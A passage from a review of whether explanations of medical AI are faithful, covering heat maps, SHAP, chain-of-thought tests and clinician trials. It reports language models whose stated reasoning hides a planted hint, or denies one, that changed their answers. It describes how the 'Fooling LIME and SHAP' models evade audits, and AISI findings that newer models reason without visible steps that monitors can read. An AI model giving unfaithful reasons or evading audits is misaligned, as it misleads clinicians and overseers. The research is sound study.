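Testing at other hospitals can also miss shortcuts. In both datasets, more of the COVID-19 patients were men, and a network of the same design could predict a patient's sex from an X-ray with an AUC of at least 0.98, even at hospitals outside its training data. A COVID-19 network could therefore use sex as a shortcut and keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital.

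A shortcut can be hard to remove even after a developer finds it. DeGrave and colleagues cropped out the side markers and trained new networks, but these did no better on outside data. The researchers suspect that the new networks relied on other differences between the sources instead. Training on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and period helped more. Those networks reached an AUC of 0.80 on outside data, compared with 0.70 for networks trained on the original Spanish dataset, despite having about a twentieth as many images.

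Some shortcuts have no specific location for a heat map to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method revealed differences in sharpness and contrast between COVID-19 images and the others in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset. A model that relied on sharpness could produce a heat map that highlights the lungs, because they would be sharper along with the rest of the image.

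The choice of map also affects what a reader notices. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. Either type of map could be misleading, and covering the wires to see whether the prediction changes would be a better test than choosing between the maps.

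### Counterfactual images of skin

A counterfactual image is a picture altered so that the model gives a different answer. Comparing the versions can reveal changes in colour or texture that a heat map cannot show. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that separate melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They reported the audit in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

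For each classifier, the team trained a generative model to turn a photograph into two realistic versions, one that the classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant. They designed the training so that the generator would change only things that affected the classifier's answer. Two dermatologists then went through thousands of images and described the differences between the two versions, without knowing which was which.

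The most common difference was how dark the lesion was. Darker lesions usually pushed the classifiers towards melanoma, which matches how dermatologists judge them. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier, which treated darker lesions as more likely to be benign in close-up images taken through a dermatoscope. It had never trained on such images. A heat map would probably have marked the lesion whether a classifier treated darkness as a sign of melanoma or of a benign lesion, so it would not have revealed ModelDerm's error.

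The classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole image. To test the tint directly, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker tints moved the output of DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model, towards benign and the output of Scanoma, one of the apps, towards malignant. Both results agreed with the counterfactual images.

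The team could not check most of the other differences in this way, because no reliable tool could change one without changing the others. The generated images can also leave the cause unclear. For example, the malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, which could mean that the classifiers respond to skin tone, to lighting or to both. The dermatologists could report only what they noticed, so the audit would not include patterns that people cannot see.

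Newer generators produce more realistic images. Eye specialists could hardly tell the retinal images in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* from real ones. This weakens the objection that altered images are too strange for the model to handle, but an image that looks normal to a doctor may still differ from the images the network was trained on.

### Heat maps against radiologists

Most evaluations of medical heat maps test whether they mark the disease. Saporta and colleagues' *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, with radiologists on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the heat maps consistently located the findings less well than the radiologists did.

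Grad-CAM, with its coarse maps, fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. It also located findings less accurately when the model was less confident, which is when a doctor might most want help.

The benchmark was important because it used measurements instead of a few chosen examples. But it is now several years old, and like other comparisons with experts' outlines, it tested the model and the heat map together.

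Results can be much better on other tasks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour in 91% of 912 images, and the average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.72. Heat maps this accurate could help a doctor find a tumour, but as with the brain MRI scans, good overlap does not prove that the network used the tumour.

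Some developers still rely on experts' opinions of the maps. For *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review could not show whether the maps looked as plausible when the model was wrong. In nine maps, the clinicians saw signs that the model was responding to artefacts. These are arguably the most useful result, because a developer could remove the artefacts from the X-rays and see whether the predictions changed.

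### Three tests of vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Developers often explain its answers with a heat map of its attention to the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested such maps on questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged.

The study mainly used three versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google. One was the original, and the other two had extra training ("light" and "full" fine-tuning below) that made their answers more consistent when a question was reworded. The study also included Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, and LLaVA-RAD, which is built for radiology. All these models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

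MedGemma divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. Sadanandan and Behzadan took the tenth of the patches with the most attention and measured how well they covered the boxes radiologists had drawn around findings in 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They then repeated the measurement with three kinds of false box. The original MedGemma scored 0.037 on the true boxes, 0.042 on shifted boxes, 0.052 on boxes placed at random far from the finding, and 0.048 on boxes of random size. The attention maps therefore covered the findings no better than they covered other places. Using attention from different layers did not help.

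The second test used 643 X-rays from CheXlocalize, on which radiologists had outlined the exact shape of each finding. Each map's score was the share of its heat that fell inside this outline, or mask. No method scored above 22% on any of the vision-language models.

That figure has to be compared with chance, because a large outline will contain some of the heat from any map. The best score, 0.214, came from the attention maps of the fully fine-tuned MedGemma. It was 0.066 higher than the score for shuffled maps, so chance was about 0.15. The attention maps contained a little information about where the findings were.

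**Occlusion.** The first two tests compare the maps with radiologists, while the third compares them with the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of the 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell:

$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patch } (r,c) \text{ covered}}$$

Here *m* is the margin by which the model prefers its answer, and *r* and *c* are the row and column of the patch. They then used a rank correlation to check whether the patches with the most attention also mattered most. Qwen3-VL used a coarser grid of 8 × 8 patches.

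| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion | 95% confidence interval | Share of occlusion effect inside the box | Share of attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | −0.121 to −0.075 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, light fine-tuning | −0.050 | −0.071 to −0.030 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, full fine-tuning | −0.168 | −0.190 to −0.146 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | −0.130 to −0.104 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
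| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | +0.117 to +0.156 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

In MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer. This test therefore doesn't support a doctor in reading the bright areas as the reason for the answer. All of these correlations are weak, though, so the test doesn't show that the dim areas were the reason either.

LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation, but its maps are not better explanations. It gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so covering patches had little effect, and its attention correlated slightly with that small effect. Sadanandan and Behzadan also cite the 0.005 in the table as a sign that the model barely used the image. That figure could also mean that LLaVA-RAD relied on areas outside the box, so the test without images is better evidence.

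Overlap with a radiologist's outline can be misleading. Full fine-tuning raised the share of MedGemma's attention maps whose hottest point fell inside the outline from 7.2% to 42.9%. But on the PadChest images, the fine-tuned model's attention conflicted with the occlusion results even more than the original model's did.

### How far to trust the occlusion test

Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence spread over several patches. An enlarged heart takes up a large part of an X-ray, and a model could still detect its outline with one patch covered. Each patch would then score close to zero, like the two redundant binding sites in the earlier toy model, and attention to the heart would look unfaithful even if the model's answer depended entirely on the heart.

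The grey fill could also matter. A grey square changes a black corner of the X-ray much more than it changes grey tissue, and the breast MRI study found that a bad fill can hide differences between heat maps. But Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and never got a positive correlation for attention, so the grey fill alone is unlikely to have hidden a good match.

Other explanation methods did no better on MedGemma. When Sadanandan and Behzadan ranked patches by the size of their effect on the margin, regardless of direction, integrated gradients had correlations between −0.208 and −0.281. RISE, which covers many random parts of the image at once, had a correlation of about 0.01.

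The correlation between attention and the occlusion results was negative on the first dataset but slightly positive on 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, another collection with radiologists' boxes. There, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053. Sadanandan and Behzadan reasonably treat the change of sign as a further reason not to rely on the maps. But the change also makes it too strong to claim that MedGemma's attention is negatively correlated with importance in general. Across both datasets, attention was close to unrelated to the occlusion results.

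As controls, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary networks trained to classify chest X-rays. The maps from both networks beat shuffled maps on every measure in the mask test, and the researchers conclude that the failures come from the vision-language heat maps, not the tests.

The controls support this less than they seem to. One classifier's maps had 0.209 of their heat inside the outlines, slightly less than the best MedGemma maps, which also beat shuffled maps. In a separate insertion test, the control network's maps beat random order by only 0.024, and the vision-language maps differed from random order by up to 0.024. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report an occlusion correlation for either classifier, so we don't know whether a good heat map would get a clearly positive score on the test that matters most for faithfulness.

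Sadanandan and Behzadan ran a simpler experiment, without heat maps, on CheXagent, a vision-language model built for chest X-rays. They covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box lowered the model's preference for its answer more than covering the random area did, by 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with a blur. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. CheXagent therefore seems to use the right region on VinDr-CXR, but there is no clear sign that it does on PadChest. A hospital would have to run this test on its own images.

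### No best method across medical images

The problem may be that developers choose the wrong explanation method. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compared 11 methods on photographs and on ten datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes CT scans, tissue slides, and images of retinas and skin. The three networks tested were ResNet-50, which is convolutional; ViT-Base, a transformer; and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text.

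Kowsar and colleagues ranked heat map methods on six measures, including insertion, deletion and how much a little noise in the image changes the map. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first overall on ResNet-50 but close to last on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM came first on ViT-Base, and occlusion came first on CLIP. They conclude that developers should choose a method to suit the network and type of image.

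The broad conclusion of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* fits the earlier evidence that faithfulness measures disagree, but its exact rankings are not safe to use because the main paper and the supplement don't match. The main paper gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67 for ResNet-50 on photographs, but the average rank calculated from the supplement's scores is 4.50. For skin images on the same network, guided backpropagation ranks first in the main paper, while occlusion ranks first in the supplement.

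The measures have problems too. Two of the six are supposed to measure different things, but they have identical values for every method in the supplement's ResNet-50 results, so the average counts one result twice. On two datasets, ResNet-50 put every image in the same class, and all 11 methods scored 0.500 on those two measures.

Kowsar and colleagues included a version of integrated gradients that follows random directions, intending it as a lower bound. On tissue slides with ResNet-50, it ranked third out of 11. Either it works better than expected or the measures barely separate good maps from bad ones on these images.

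Stability, the measure on which the methods differed most, is also a poor substitute for faithfulness, because a method that drew the same map for every patient would be perfectly stable. The benchmark left out both chest X-ray datasets. It also left out every image that the networks had classified wrongly, so it can't show how heat maps behave when a diagnosis is wrong.

### Auditing a model or vouching for a diagnosis

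Heat maps that are individually unreliable can still be useful to someone who looks at many of them. Suppose a method marks the chest drain on 50% of X-rays with drains when the model relies on the drain, and on 5% when the model uses the edge of the lung. A developer who checks 100 of these X-rays would expect about 50 marked drains in the first case and about five in the second, so she could easily tell which model she had.

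Suppose a doctor thinks the hospital is equally likely to have either model, and she sees only one patient's map, which does not mark the drain. The chance that the hospital's model relies on the drain falls only from 50% to 34%, because the model that relies on the drain leaves it unmarked in half of its maps.

Looking at more maps helps only if their errors vary from image to image. A method that traces sharp edges will mark the drain for both models, however many X-rays the developer checks. More maps also won't locate a shortcut such as sharpness, which is everywhere in the image. The developer therefore has to change the suspected feature and run the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. They recommend examining heat maps across a whole population of images, but warn that doing this rigorously takes a lot of work.

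The evidence supports using heat maps to identify what a model may be relying on, which an experiment can then test. It doesn't support trusting an individual diagnosis because its map looks sensible. A map that has proved accurate for a particular finding, like the lung CT maps, can show a doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to judge the finding from the scan itself. To check whether the model used that area, software could cover it, then cover several other areas of the same size, and show how much each change affected the answer.

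## Are explanations from patient-record and language models faithful?

Many medical models use patient records instead of images. A risk model takes values such as age, blood tests and past admissions, and returns the probability of an outcome. SHAP is a common way to explain these predictions, and *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) lists studies that used it in critical care, cancer, endocrinology and geriatrics. A language model takes the case as text and can write an explanation along with its answer. In both cases, the doctor gets reasons in medical terms but cannot tell from them alone whether they reflect how the model produced its output.

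### Two inputs that always agree

Patient records contain many inputs that carry almost the same information. For example, a blood test measures creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Laboratories use the result to calculate eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Let $x_1$ be 1 if creatinine is high and $x_2$ be 1 if eGFR is low. Suppose that the two always agree, that half of all patients have both flags, and that a risk model uses only the first:

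$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

The model predicts 1 for a patient with both flags, and its average prediction is 0.5. Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 between the two features. Computing them requires the model's expected output when only $x_2$ is known.

The interventional version sets $x_2$ to 1 and draws $x_1$ from all patients, as if the two were unrelated. Half of them have high creatinine, so the expected output is 0.5. The conditional version, also called observational, draws $x_1$ only from patients whose $x_2$ is 1. All of them have high creatinine, so the expected output is 1.

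| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for $x_1$** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Score for $x_2$** | 0 | 0.25 |

Each score averages what the feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. In the conditional version, $x_2$ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is 0.25 even though the model never uses it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) analyses the same model but allows the two features to differ in some patients. If they agree in 90% of patients, the conditional score for $x_2$ is still 0.2.

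The interventional version is right about this model, but it has a weakness of its own. It runs the model on patients with high creatinine and a normal eGFR, who do not exist in this example. Consider a second model:

$$\tilde f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The bracket is zero for every real patient, so the two models make the same predictions for all of them. The conditional scores stay at 0.25 each, but the interventional scores are now 3 and −2.5. These interventional scores describe the formula correctly, but they depend on model behaviour that data from real patients could not reveal, much like the arbitrary part of a DNA gradient. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland rejected interventional values for risk management because of such implausibly large scores, while Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended them for almost all uses.

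### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither interventional nor conditional values are right in general. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they share credit among features that carry the same information.

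Interventional and conditional scores differed for a linear model of death within five years, built on a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model's inputs were age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero, but its conditional score was substantial because it is correlated with the inputs.

In another experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests might prefer that list, but it describes the model less faithfully.

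The interventional version is better for a doctor who wants to know why a model predicted a high risk for a patient. The conditional version is useful for finding proxies. For example, if a developer leaves ethnicity out of a model that can still infer it from other inputs, conditional values can give ethnicity credit, while interventional values give it zero by design.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using conditional expectations, but their simplified calculation uses interventional expectations, so a reader of a SHAP plot needs to know which version the software computed.

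### Reading the list as causes

Neither version identifies what to treat. In the mortality model, higher systolic blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death. A faithful explanation would show this, and a clinician who took the relationship as causal would leave high blood pressure untreated. The pattern more likely arose because some people with low blood pressure were frail or already on treatment, though the study did not investigate this. A score of zero can also mislead. Body mass index scored zero because it was not an input to the model, so its score does not show whether weight matters.

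Some developers word model outputs in a way that invites readers to mistake a change in the model's prediction for a change in the patient's risk. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed patient cases with SHAP plots, LIME explanations and statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The model supports only the weaker claim that its predicted risk would fall by that amount if someone entered a lower cholesterol value. Whether the patient's actual risk would fall depends on how the cholesterol was lowered and what causes the disease. The clinicians rated the whole-model SHAP plots highest, at 4.5 out of 5, but these ratings measure how plausible the clinicians found the plots, not how faithfully the plots describe the model.

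### How often the methods disagree

Direct measurements on patient records are scarce, so the best recent figures come from related data. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied five explanation methods to a language model that sorts medical abstracts. The highest average agreement score for any pair of methods was only 0.31, between SHAP and LIME, which both work by altering the input. SHAP and an attention-based method scored 0.19. The methods agreed less when the model was less confident.

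*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper from health researchers in Singapore, cites a survey in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. This figure doesn't measure what share of predictions have conflicting explanations.

SHAP can also give different explanations for the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran it on the same model and prediction and found that the top-ranked features changed, even where the sizes of the scores looked stable. These differences come from random choices in the calculation, so a hospital could detect them by running SHAP several times before showing anyone the "top three" reasons.

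*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with matching predictions can get different SHAP scores. In the kidney example, this would happen if one model used only creatinine and another used only eGFR. So a doctor who sees the top feature change after a software update may be seeing a real change in the model, even if its predictions stayed the same.

Some evidence favours SHAP. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) built a simple predictor from each method's explanations and measured how well it reproduced the original model's outputs on real tabular data. SHAP did best and LIME worst, with a gap of 0.258 in R² (a score on which 1 is perfect). LIME improved a lot after rescaling, so its scores were informative but wrongly scaled. The test suits SHAP, whose scores add up to the prediction by design, and it does not settle how to divide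 credit between correlated inputs.

### Hiding bias from SHAP and LIME

A developer can deliberately exploit the artificial patients. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminate against a group of people while SHAP and LIME point to harmless features.

The trick works because SHAP and LIME both query the model with altered inputs, many of which look unlike real records. The developer trains a detector to tell real records from altered ones. The model then bases its decision on, say, ethnicity when the input looks real and on an irrelevant feature when it looks altered. The queries mostly trigger the second rule, so both methods report the irrelevant feature as the main reason.

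An honest developer would not build such a model, so this is not evidence that ordinary SHAP plots hide discrimination. But it means a seller's SHAP plot cannot prove that a model is fair. An auditor would do better to compare the model's predictions for real patients from different groups who have similar clinical findings, because the model has to apply its biased rule to real patients.

### A written reason is another output

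Language models seem to avoid these problems because they state their reasons in plain words. But a language model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, one piece of text at a time. With *x* for the question, *c* for the written reasoning (often called a chain of thought) and *y* for the answer, the process is

$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c)$$

A language model might reach a diagnosis through the reasoning steps it writes, or it might reach the diagnosis directly from the question and write steps that fit. Both processes could produce the same text. If the model writes its reasons after the answer, they cannot have caused that answer.

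Checking whether an explanation is medically correct does not show whether it is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be complete and correct even though its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. Researchers therefore change something and check whether the answer and the stated reasons change together.

### Planting a hint

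In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 US medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset. The models got 86–92% right. The researchers then added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer and checked whether the explanations mentioned this hint.

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Mentioned the hint |
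|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

The explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini were unfaithful because they left out the user's suggested answer, which had changed the models' own. It is unsurprising that such a suggestion would influence a model. But a doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis when asking for advice could get the same diagnosis back, with medical reasons that look independent of the suggestion.

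*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 1,804 medical questions, seven kinds of hint and seven models. The hints included a user's suggestion, a highlighted option and a supposed earlier answer by the model. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. QwQ-32B scored highest, at up to 84%, while GPT-4o scored 20–30%. The printed formula divides by all questions, but QwQ-32B resisted most hints, so a score of 84% makes sense only as a share of the answers that switched to the hinted option.

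The average score was below 10% for two kinds of hint. One of them, the supposed earlier answer, rarely changed the models' answers, so its score is based on relatively few cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer. This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning false, but it helps a doctor less, because the omitted hint decided most of the answers in Afolabi and colleagues' test. It is also harder to excuse a denial as an omission, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

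### Changing a patient detail

Hints are artificial, so other researchers change details about the patient instead. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) altered details in MedQA questions, such as test results, and measured how much each change affected the model's answer. They compared this effect with how often the model's explanations cited the detail. A model with faithful explanations should more often cite the details that have larger effects.

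GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match, with a 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77. On one question that the paper examines closely, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27. The patient's mental status on arrival affected its answer more than any other detail, but its explanations never mentioned it. A reader could not have found this error from the explanations, though a single question is little evidence about the model in general.

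Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, made similar changes on a much larger scale. They reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. For 11 models with public weights, they recorded whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
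| **Reasoning did not mention the new detail** | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| **Reasoning mentioned the new detail** | 7.6% | 2.9% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as their main evidence that the reasoning is disconnected from the question, but many of these cases may not be faults. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. A good doctor might also leave out a detail that makes no difference. Other cases are plain errors, such as when Llama-3.1-8B kept reasoning about acute mountain sickness after the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question.

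The 16.6% is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. The models ran without randomness, so the edit must have caused the change in the answer. When an edit changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention it about 85% of the time. Two of the 11 models account for nearly half of these cases, so the problem is much rarer in most of the others.

### Editing the reasoning

Xu and colleagues also edited the models' reasoning. They cut it short, deleted or reordered steps, or replaced a key word, then let the model continue from the edited text. In this test of 14 models, three of them commercial, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 models.

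If the written steps determined the answer, damaging them should have reduced accuracy. But the models could still see the question and continue writing, so they may have repaired the damage. Xu and colleagues have better evidence from a simpler comparison, in which nine of the models answered about as well without written reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 points. These multiple-choice questions did not need written steps, so the result may not hold for harder cases.

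Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, which would also mean that the text misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check the answer against the facts of the case.

Afolabi and colleagues required each reasoning step to quote a phrase from the question, then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that most stated reasons were not the real ones. But medical questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In one of their examples, a baby has repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A model could rely on all three and still reach the diagnosis with one missing, like the gene with two redundant binding sites.

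They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but this compares the rate of corrected wrong answers with the rate of spoiled right answers, and the two groups differ greatly in size. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct and 92 right ones to spoil. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

### Answers without visible reasoning

All these tests used models that are now small or out of date. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening in newer models.

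One of these is the need to write reasoning down. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes on a wider set of tasks. The Stack quotes the UK's AI minister as writing that Astra also "has greater control over what appears in that reasoning".

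AISI tested models on maths problems, so these figures don't measure how often a model's reasons for a diagnosis are unfaithful. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still use those steps when it does write them. But one argument for trusting written reasoning was that models have to write out their steps to solve hard problems, and that argument is now much weaker. A model that can solve hard problems without written steps might not need them for a diagnosis that takes a doctor half an hour.

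A hospital can still test a stated reason without seeing how the model reached its answer. If the stated reason for diagnosing a heart attack is a raised troponin level (a sign of heart damage), software can change the troponin result to normal, along with any other finding that implies a raised level, and run the case again. If the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it stay the same, the doctor has good grounds to doubt that the troponin level was the reason.

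## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

An unfaithful explanation, like the random words in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, might help a doctor make better decisions, and a faithful one might not. Researchers therefore have to test the effect on decisions separately from faithfulness, by comparing clinicians who get the AI's advice with an explanation to clinicians who get the same advice without one. A comparison with clinicians who get no AI advice mostly measures the value of the advice.

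In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The results appear in a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map explaining it. Most of the 6-point gain therefore came from the prediction. Adding the heat map raised accuracy by 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant.

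The team had chosen the heat map method, SmoothGrad, from 16 candidates for its faithfulness to the model, so a careless choice of method doesn't explain the result. The model alone was 88.0% accurate, about the same as the neurosurgeons who used it. When the heat maps did change a neurosurgeon's mind, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

### Why right and wrong advice need separate figures

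Suppose an AI is right in a share *p* of cases. An explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by *g* points in those cases and lowers it by *l* points in the others. Then

$$\text{overall effect} = p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept the AI's answer might have *g* = 5 and *l* = 15. It would then add 3 points overall if the AI is right 90% of the time, but subtract 1 point if the AI is right 70% of the time. In both cases, clinicians are no better at telling good advice from bad.

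The overall figure therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong in the experiment, which the researchers usually decide. An explanation that improved calibration would lead clinicians to reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. An average over all cases can't show whether this happened.

### A biased model with revealing heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of bad advice in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments,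 according to the magazine *The Hospitalist*.

The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Heat maps accompanied the predictions for 226 randomly chosen clinicians but not for the other 231. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

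| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, clinicians who had heat maps gained 1.5 points more than those who didn't, but the two intervals overlap widely. With the biased model, clinicians who had heat maps lost an estimated 2.3 points less (the figures in the table are rounded). The interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference is not significant, and the heat maps may have done anything from slight harm to undoing more than half of the loss. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have been about 4 points worse off than with no AI.

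The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model in this trial that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The team had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps showed the problem, because they highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, and left the lungs unmarked. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

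This is the earlier case of Model B, where a faithful heat map looks wrong and exposes the shortcut. A developer could act on such a map, but the clinicians mostly did not, and we can't tell why from the trial. They saw the biased model on only three patients, mixed in with the others, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. They may also have dismissed a highlighted collarbone as noise, which would be reasonable for anyone who has seen many medical heat maps. Jabbour thinks the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating", which takes some knowledge of how models fail.

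Heat maps have helped in other experiments. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites work by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. In a melanoma experiment, explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) by 2.8 points compared with AI without explanations.

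The lung result may differ from the *JAMA* one because of the task. A radiologist searching for a lesion can check the spot a heat map highlights on the X-ray itself, but to catch a hidden bias in the model, she has to infer from the map that the whole prediction is worthless. Even in search tasks, heat maps don't reliably protect against errors. Ud Din and colleagues describe a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those heat maps by hand, so a poor attribution method can't explain the result.

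### Skin disease: lay people and physicians

Text explanations can be more persuasive than heat maps. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both on nearly 800 people. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures here come from the earlier preprint.

The first experiment involved 623 people with no medical background. They each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also got an explanation. AI advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each group, in percentage points.

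| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
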